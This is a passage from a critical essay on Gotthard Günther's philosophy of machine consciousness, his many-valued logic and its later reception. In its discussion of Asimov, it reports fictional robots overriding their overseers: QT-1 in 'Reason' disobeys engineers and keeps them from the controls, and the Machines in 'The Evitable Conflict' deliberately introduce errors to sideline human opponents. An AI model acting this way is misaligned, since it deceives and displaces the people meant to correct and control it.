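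Towards the end of the essay, Günther gives a second explanation that doesn't fit the first. In this one, the designer turns consciousness into action by building the machine, and the machine turns part of that action back into consciousness. It doesn't produce consciousness or have any of its "own". Günther says it cannot turn all of the action back, because the finished brain would then dissolve into "smoke, ideas and raw material". To turn any of it back, the machine must store the information that its maker built it and set it in motion, and how he did both. Günther calls this stored information the initial contact.

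If an exact copy of the machine came together by accident, it would be conscious under the first explanation, because its loop would work just as well, but not under the second, because no maker had put consciousness into it. Günther seems not to have noticed that he had to choose between the two explanations.

### What the machine could not know

The machine's awareness would contain only data about the outside world. It could think about crocodiles, but it would never experience systems I and II, so it would not know that it had mechanisms or which logic united its data. Günther calls it a "hundred-per-cent extrovert". It could never write a book on the theory of its own thinking. Humans can do psychology because they can discover that their minds have mechanisms. Aristotle could write down his logic only because his awareness extended to system II.

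This is hard to reconcile with the initial contact, which includes information about how the designer built the machine. A machine that can use this information has a description of its own mechanisms. Perhaps Günther meant that the information works in the background and never reaches zone Ia. The machine would then also be unaware of its origin, which would weaken what he later says about one of Asimov's robots.

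Even without the initial contact, the conclusion is too strong. Anatomists discovered neurons by examining other bodies, not by looking inward, and inferred that their own brains had them too. An extrovert robot could likewise take apart another robot of the same model, study the conclusions it drew from various premises, and write an accurate theory of how that model thinks, which would also apply to the robot that wrote it. The robot might not grasp the sentence "this book is about me", but it could read the serial number on its own arm and work out that the machine with that number was one of those the book described. Günther also says that introspection is no use for understanding consciousness, so he has little basis for making it a requirement for Aristotle.

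### Three loops for Asimov's robots

Günther thinks Asimov's robots are more intelligent than his design allows. To match them, a mechanical brain would need three feedback loops, running through a three-valued, a four-valued and a five-valued logic respectively. He gives no reason for these numbers. He also says that no human brain can imagine what one could think with four or five values, or will be able to for a long time. People can construct such systems on paper, but nobody knows what the formulas mean.

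This stopped being true for four values no later than 1977, when the American logician Nuel Belnap described a four-valued logic for computers that receive conflicting reports. The four values are that the computer has been told a statement is true, told it is false, told both, or told neither. These may not be the values Günther had in mind, but they are easy to understand.

The three loops also raise a problem for Günther's view of the self. In *I, Robot*, most of Asimov's robots say "I" as readily as people do. In Günther's scheme, loop B belongs to the designer, whose mind stands in for the robot's missing "I". If engineers could produce Asimov's robots by building loops B and C into the machine, they would have built self-consciousness, which Günther reserves for humans "for all eternity". If the extra loops only made the machine cleverer, the result would not be Asimov's robots. Günther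 avoids the choice by treating the stories as science that has arrived some centuries early. He reads the "positronic brain", whose workings Asimov never explains, as a symbol of the new science that thinking machines would need.

### The robot that denied its makers

In "Reason", two engineers, Powell and Donovan, assemble a robot called QT-1 on a space station that beams solar energy to the planets. QT-1 refuses to believe that beings inferior to itself made it, and founds a religion around the station's energy converter.

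Günther calls this technically impossible. He argues that a robot's thinking is borrowed from its designer and so must include information about the designer, which QT-1's ideas would contradict. The argument relies on the claim in his "Wing 4" commentary that a mechanical brain would break down rather than accept a contradiction.

But Powell tells QT-1 where it came from, and QT-1 rejects this without contradicting itself. It reads every book in the station's library and decides that its "Master", the converter, made them for humans, who need simple explanations. When the engineers assemble another robot while it watches, QT-1 replies that they have only put together parts that the Master created. A mind can store the statement "Powell says he built me" and consistently believe that Powell is wrong. To rule this out, the initial contact would have to be a premise that the robot can never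 revise. An engineer might manage that, but the robot would be equally unable to doubt a false premise installed in the same way. Powell, who complains that cold logic can prove anything given the right postulates, understands the problem better than Günther does.

Günther could have made the better objection that a complete extrovert could not begin QT-1's reasoning. QT-1 starts from the certainty that it exists because it thinks, and reaches its conclusions after two days of "concentrated introspection".

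The story also counts against the trust Günther places in thinking machines in the "Wing 4" commentary. QT-1 reasons carefully, hardly ever contradicts itself, and is wrong about almost everything beyond the station's walls. Yet during an electron storm, when a slight error would have burned hundreds of square miles of the Earth, it holds the beam on its target more steadily than any human could. Powell decides that its beliefs don't matter and leaves it in charge.

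### Why a conscious machine would need morals

Powell explains QT-1's behaviour with the Three Laws of Robotics, which the manufacturer builds into every robot. A robot may not harm a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. QT-1 can control the beam better than the engineers can. It disobeys them because keeping them away from the controls protects people, whether it knows this or not.

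Günther takes the need for such a code to be the theme of the whole book, and he goes further, claiming that nobody could build a conscious machine without one. His only argument is that thinking, even borrowed thinking, presupposes spontaneity, and that spontaneity needs ethical guidelines. In the second step he confuses what people need from a machine with what the machine needs in order to run. A factory can build a car without brakes, even though the car would be dangerous. Animals and newborn children, to which Günther compares his machine, are conscious in his view and have no moral code. In the "Wing 4" commentary he had also denied that a mechanical brain could feel or will anything, so it is unclear what its ethics would guide. A code could still limit what the machine does, but only as a safety device that engineers could leave out.

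The technical claim does have a basis in Asimov's fiction. In "Robbie", a father assures his wife that their daughter's robot nursemaid would stop working long before anything could alter its First Law. Günther seems to have mistaken a rule of Asimov's fictional world for a fact about machines.

Günther is more convincing when he says that building ethics into a machine leads to many kinds of difficulty. In "Runaround", Donovan casually orders a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool on Mercury. The order draws the robot forward and its unusually strong self-protection drives it back, so it circles the pool at the distance where the two balance. It stops only when Powell risks his life and the First Law overrides both. Each law works as intended, and the trouble comes from the laws' relative strength. Günther finds a good deal of depth in such episodes but doesn't analyse any of them.

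### The rule of the Machines and the American mind

Günther rejects only the last story outright. In "The Evitable Conflict", four Machines plan the world's economy, and small errors appear in their results. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines are making these errors on purpose to remove their human opponents from positions of influence, because they now apply the First Law to humanity as a whole.

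Günther objects that humanity here abdicates from history. He says a European trained in historical thinking will smile at the idea, because the ultimate conflicts of human history lie too deep ever to arise at the level on which machines exist. He doesn't name one of these conflicts or explain what makes them so deep. Asimov does give an argument, through the politician Stephen Byerley. Byerley says that Europe fought over whether the Habsburgs or their French rivals should rule it, and in the same centuries over whether it should be Catholic or Protestant. Each time people thought that only force could decide, but the question faded when economic and social conditions changed. Calvin doesn't find this very profound, and it is certainly too neat, but a critic who believes in deeper conflicts ought to answer it.

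The objection is also surprising because Günther had sided with the ruling machine in "Wing 4". He could defend both positions. In the earlier commentary, people owe the machine obedience only where it has established a truth, and it is powerless against human motives too deep for it to express. If history comes from such motives, no machine can take it over. That would be a reasonable argument, but Günther doesn't make it in the afterword. One of Asimov's officials comes close when he says that the Machines are only tools, and that finding new data and devising new concepts remains the task of the human brain.

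Günther explains the story by its author's nationality. He thinks Americans dimly feel that world history so far has been an affair of the eastern hemisphere and doesn't concern them. Whatever people no longer care about becomes a merely technical problem, he says, so Americans think about history like a factory manager who wants to improve production. He then extends this explanation to cybernetics. In his view, the new people of the western hemisphere no longer identify with the classical forms of thought that the Old World laboriously developed, and they try to banish these forms from their own minds into the thinking robot. In his "Wing 4" commentary, he had considered whether this break with tradition was a relapse into primitive life or the start of a new spiritual culture, and preferred the second interpretation.

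Günther asserts all this without support. He quotes no cyberneticist who wanted to be rid of classical thought, and Wiener chose the German philosopher Leibniz as the patron saint of cybernetics. Günther's own account of the idea's origins also counts against him. In the "Wing 4" commentary he traces the thinking machine from the medieval Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull through Pascal and Leibniz. In the 1953 article he credits Kant with discovering the mechanism behind system III, and Hegel with recognising that consciousness is a feedback loop.

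## From the essay to a metaphysics of cybernetics

After 1952 Günther continued to argue, as he had in the Asimov afterword, that engineers can transfer mental activity to machines and that some part of the self always stays behind, though his reasons for both claims kept changing.

### Three ways to say "and"

The afterword relied on a many-valued logic to steer the conscious machine but gave no example of one. Günther worked one out for American science fiction readers in *The Soul of a Robot*. A magazine index dates the article to winter 1955. The web copy gives 1959, but the text calls a 1953 paper "recent", so 1955 is more likely.

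The article also revises the goal, as Günther now thinks it is a mistake to copy the human brain. He points out that people who wanted to travel faster invented the wheel instead of building vehicles with legs. He recalls telling a professor's wife at a party that a machine could imitate her husband's calculus teaching more easily than a housemaid's work. He was right, since programs were solving college calculus problems by the early 1960s and housework has proved much harder. He says the proper aim is a "para-human" brain that thinks with three values. In his view, people cannot think that way, but they can calculate the laws of such a logic, and they can build what they can calculate.

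Günther starts with ordinary AND. If 1 stands for true and 2 for false, "p and q" takes the higher of the two numbers, so it is true only when both parts are. With a third value, the same rule gives the robot's AND, which is 3 if either part is 3, otherwise 2 if either part is 2, and otherwise 1. Other orders of preference give other operations. He assigns the order 3-1-2 to an imaginary alien made of antimatter, whose mind swaps true and false, and 2-3-1 to human beings as the robot would represent them. Swapping the two statements doesn't change the result, so six pairs of values cover all nine cases.

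| Values of p and q | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot AND (3-2-1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Alien AND (3-1-2) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Human AND (2-3-1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

On a sunny, windless day, the alien's sentence "the sun shines and the wind blows" is true. Günther calls this manifestly absurd and concludes that humans could never reach such a mind without a robot to mediate. (His prose gives the value as 2, but his table has 1, which the argument requires.) The sentence is absurd only if the connecting word is "and", and on the values 1 and 2 the alien row is the table for "or". In a footnote, Günther himself derives it as NOT (NOT p AND NOT q), which is how textbooks define "p or q". He also challenges readers to find a second AND in two-valued logic. His own method produces one in a single step, because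 reversing the order 2-1 to 1-2 gives "or" again. Anyone who knew that the aliens swap true and false could translate for them without a robot.

People can also understand the tables with the third value, although Günther tells his readers not to try. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz had used the "human" table since 1920 for statements about an undecided future. In this table, a statement joined by AND is false if one part is already false, however the other part turns out. In 1938 the Russian logician Dmitri Bochvar read the third value as "meaningless" and treated the whole statement as meaningless if any part was. His AND is the same as Günther's robot row, and his OR is the same as the alien one. Binary computers run all three tables. Databases follow the "human" table when an entry is missing, and spreadsheets follow the other two when a cell contains an error.

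The best reply comes from Günther's later view of his own logic. As Kronthaler explains, Łukasiewicz put his extra value between true and false, whereas Günther came to treat extra values as places outside the original pair. Three values form three pairs, and each pair is a place with its own two-valued logic. At each place an operation can pick the higher number, like AND, or the lower, like OR. The robot's operation is AND at every place. The alien's is OR for the pair 1 and 2, and the human's is OR for the pair 2 and 3. This gives 2³ = 8 possible patterns, six of which come from ranking the three values. The other two run in a circle: in one, 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, and the other is the reverse. No ranking of the values can produce these two patterns, so the places do add something to the logic.

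On this view the tables are only a notation for several standpoints, each with its own true and false, and none ranking above the others. In a fitting story Günther tells, a rabbi agrees with one friend who proves that people have no soul, then with another who proves that they do, and then with a third who protests that the first two cannot both be right. A binary computer running the tables would merely describe all these standpoints from a single standpoint.

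The reply saves the theory, but Günther would have to give up his argument that the robot can be built. He had said that engineers could build the robot's logic because they could calculate it. Simulating an addition gives the real sum, while simulating a storm doesn't produce real rain. He would have to explain why occupying several standpoints is more like a storm than an addition, and calculation alone can't settle that.

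### Reflection that stays in the world

"Seele und Maschine" (1955) begins with a letter from an anthropologist, who asks why people who picture the world as a machine have no theology, while those who picture it as a web of sympathies or as the act of a creator always have gods. Günther answers that in the religious pictures reflection leaves the world, because the soul returns to God at death. In the mechanical picture, people put their reflection into matter, and it stays there.

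Günther distinguishes three kinds of order. Natural things have an order with no reflection in it. In a classical machine, human thought has arranged the parts but not their relation to the surroundings. A Rolls-Royce at the bottom of the Rhine may be perfectly built, yet nothing in its construction takes account of the water. A brain machine manages its own relation to its surroundings, and so does for one body what consciousness does for an animal.

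Günther rejects the critics' complaint that such machines rob people of their souls. He claims that people grow richer inwardly the more reflection they hand over. They can let go of a mental function, he argues, only once they have found a deeper layer in themselves and no longer identify with the old one. This order of events is doubtful. People built calculating machines because arithmetic was slow and dull, and they did not first have to discover anything about themselves. Kronthaler, who admires Günther, supplies a counterexample. He writes that computers could have taught people that calculation is not what makes them human, but people made the computer their general metaphor for thinking.

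In the essay, Günther is also less confident than in the afterword that a machine with the right loop would be conscious. He now finds it senseless to ask whether a machine "has" consciousness before settling what "has" means, since a person doesn't have thoughts in the way that grass has a colour. He asks instead whether people might one day feel compelled to interpret a machine as conscious. This question is easier to investigate, but it is about people rather than machines. Some users of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, already felt understood by it, although it mostly turned their statements into questions.

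### Von Neumann's machine and the missing maker

Günther's main new example is John von Neumann's design for a machine that reproduces itself. The machine has a part that does physical work, a mechanical brain that directs this part, and a "tail" that holds a complete description of both. The brain turns the description into instructions, and the machine follows them to build a second machine. It then copies the tail and attaches the copy to the new machine. Because the machine uses the description first as instructions and then as text to copy, the description need not contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever.

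If the tail leaves some choices to chance, the differences add up over the generations until nobody has designed the latest machines in any strict sense. Günther concludes that the old relation of creator and creature, in which the maker fully understands the creature, no longer holds.

This undermines the 1952 picture, in which the designer's mind supplied the robot's "I". After a hundred generations, no designer's mind contains the plan, and tracing the "I" back through the parent machines leads to an engineer who never thought of this descendant. The tail preserves one part of the older theory, the machine's stored record of its own construction, but this record doesn't need to mention a person.

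"Homunkulus und Robot", which appeared in the first edition of *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen* in 1957, tries to restore the maker's role. Günther contrasts the robot with the homunculus, the little man whom alchemists hoped to grow in a flask. The alchemist supplies a formula and watches nature repeat its own history in miniature. Even if he succeeded, he would learn nothing about consciousness, because he would have had no part in producing it. The cybernetic engineer works with two materials, matter and information, and imposes the laws of his own thinking on the laws of matter, so he can recognise himself in the result.

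By this standard, von Neumann's descendants are closer to the homunculus than to the robot. So are today's language models, whose abilities arise in training rather than from a design.

The essay also claims that the total information in the world, like its matter and energy, can neither grow nor shrink, but only become more or less legible. This is hard to reconcile with the afterword. It undoes Günther's earlier distinction between producing information and merely transforming it, since brains too could only transform a fixed total. He could redefine "producing" as making hidden information legible, but then a calculator would also produce information whenever it solves an equation.

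### Object, process and subject

*Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen*, subtitled "A Metaphysics of Cybernetics", grew out of guest lectures in Hamburg that the sociologist Helmut Schelsky and the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had arranged in 1955. In it, Günther argues that matter and mind are not enough to describe reality, because information belongs to neither. Wiener had separated information from matter, and Günther also separates it from the subject, since people can detach it from themselves and put it into a machine. He therefore gives up his 1952 description of information as "contents of consciousness", which had guaranteed that whatever produces information must be conscious.

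The new scheme consists of the object, the reflective process (or information), and the subject. Classical metaphysics held that thought and being ultimately coincide. Günther replaces this single identity with three partial ones, each of which leaves something out.

| Identity | What it equates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Of being | Object and reflective process | Subject |
| Of reflection | Reflective process and subject | Object |
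| Transcendental | Object and subject | Reflective process |

A chess program can illustrate this, though the example is not Günther's. An engineer may treat the program's reasoning as currents in a chip and leave out the player. A player may recognise her own reasoning in the program and forget the chip. Her doctor may treat her as a body and leave out the reasoning.

The scheme also separates "I" from "you". Other people appear among the objects in the world, but they are subjects, and nobody can look inside their minds. According to Kronthaler, two-valued thinking overlooks the difference, and he sees the result in utopians, who look within themselves for the rules by which everyone else should live. Günther hopes that by building a thinking machine together, people will create an image of their subjectivity that all of them can examine.

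That hope does not depend on the metaphysics, which is less secure. Any three things form three pairs, so the table follows once someone grants three components. The claim that none reduces to the others still needs proof. A message can pass from paper to radio and stay the same, so it is not identical with any particular piece of matter. But a knot can likewise pass from one rope to another, and few people would count knots as a third component of reality. The physicist Rolf Landauer held that information always has a physical form, and in 1961 he argued that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant.

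Günther also needs a place for thought in nature. He agrees that a coffee mill cannot learn to think, because natural laws fix everything it does. At the subatomic level, however, the laws are only statistical, and he believes engineers could fit reflective functions into the gaps these laws leave. Engineers have instead designed computer transistors, which depend on quantum physics, to switch as reliably as possible, and programs now prove theorems without using any such gaps.

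### A limit that recedes

In 1952 Günther drew a fixed line between consciousness and self-consciousness, but in the book that line moves. Engineers can transfer more and more reflection to machines without reaching a finite limit, yet the machine never becomes a complete "I". Kronthaler compares people's progress in understanding themselves this way to a curve approaching an asymptote.

The comparison can be read in two ways. The gap between machine and self might shrink like the gap between 1 and the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never reaches 1 but gets as close as anyone likes. The difference would then eventually become too small for anyone to notice. Or the self might recede like a horizon, which stays just as far away as one moves toward it. Günther's talk of an inexhaustible inner life suggests the second reading, but then he needs to explain what always remains. Kronthaler's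 explanation is that whatever people can split off into a machine cannot have been their real, inner self. No machine could ever refute this, because each new ability would drop out of the definition of the self, but it also no longer predicts anything about what machines will be unable to do.

Günther's position had shifted considerably by the enlarged edition of 1963. There he writes that the question of whether humans are superior to a machine with fully reflective "consciousness" is badly posed and, on closer inspection, meaningless. Yet the edition also reprints the afterword, which declares it irrefutably certain that nobody will ever design a full human self-consciousness.

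### The later work

Günther met the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch in 1960 and considered it the most important encounter of his research career. It led to his post at the physicist Heinz von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory in Illinois. McCulloch had shown in 1945 how a simple nerve net could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the same circle that appears among the three-valued operations. Günther developed his logic of places into a theory of "polycontexturality", in which reality consists of many domains, each with its own two-valued logic. In "Cognition and Volition" (1971) he treated knowing and willing as two sides of one activity. In knowing, the surroundings shape the subject's picture of them, and in willing, the subject shapes its surroundings. Twenty years earlier, in the "Wing 4" commentary, he had trusted thinking machines because engineers could not mechanise the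 will.

### Readers and critics

The book never sold widely. Its publisher printed 3,000 copies in 1957, 2,000 in 1963 and 1,075 in 2002, and Kronthaler attributes the last printing to the editors' enthusiasm rather than demand. He finds the longest part of the 1963 edition, on idealism and materialism in the Cold War, somewhat long-winded and perhaps obsolete. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann drew on Günther's logic, but most readers ignored his philosophy of technology.

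Language models have revived interest in Günther's idea. The sociologists Vogd and Harth (2023), in *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen – die Mechanik des Bewusstseins*, argue that machines with a subjective perspective are becoming a reality, if they are not one already. They used GPT-4 as a conversation partner, or even co-author, while writing. For them, producing information means marking something as relevant and ignoring the rest. Even a program that leaves no room for choice does this, because a slightly different program would have picked out something else. They add that we normally can't see how such a system reaches its results, just as we can't see what goes on inside a child who has been asked to tidy a room, and that it is therefore natural to ascribe something like subjectivity to both. But being hard to predict is not evidence of subjectivity, since the weather is hard to predict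 too. Their definition of information is clearer than Günther's, but it also covers a coin sorter, so meeting it is no reason to think that a machine has a subjective perspective.

Bierter (2024), in *Die "zweite Maschine"*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same author. He holds that today's computer is still a classical machine because it rests on two-valued logic, works through its steps in sequence, and only transforms the information it receives. He adds that the will belongs to a part of subjectivity that no machine can contain. This position is closer to the afterword but has the same difficulty, because Bierter needs a case in which a brain produces information in a way that a computer does not. He also accepts that human reflection is flowing into machines ever faster and that people can no longer consider themselves the only intelligent beings. Both claims are hard to reconcile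 with a machine that produces nothing of its own.

Mikhailovsky (2024), in *"Consciousness of Machines" (1957, 1963) by Gotthard Günter*, is concerned more with Günther's place in German thought than with whether he was right. After the war, conservative critics such as Martin Heidegger and Friedrich Georg Jünger had described technology as a danger to humanity or to nature. Mikhailovsky reads the 1963 edition, along with a lecture that Schelsky gave in 1961, as part of a turn away from these critics and towards technocratic thinking. The turn did not last, and in 1980 the philosopher Günther Anders attacked the idea of gradually extending cybernetics to every human activity, including politics.

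According to Mikhailovsky, Günther saw no existential threat in technology as such, because all technology presupposes that subjects exist and no mechanisation can affect self-consciousness. This is a poor reason not to worry, because a machine that governed a country badly could ruin its citizens' lives while leaving their self-consciousness intact.
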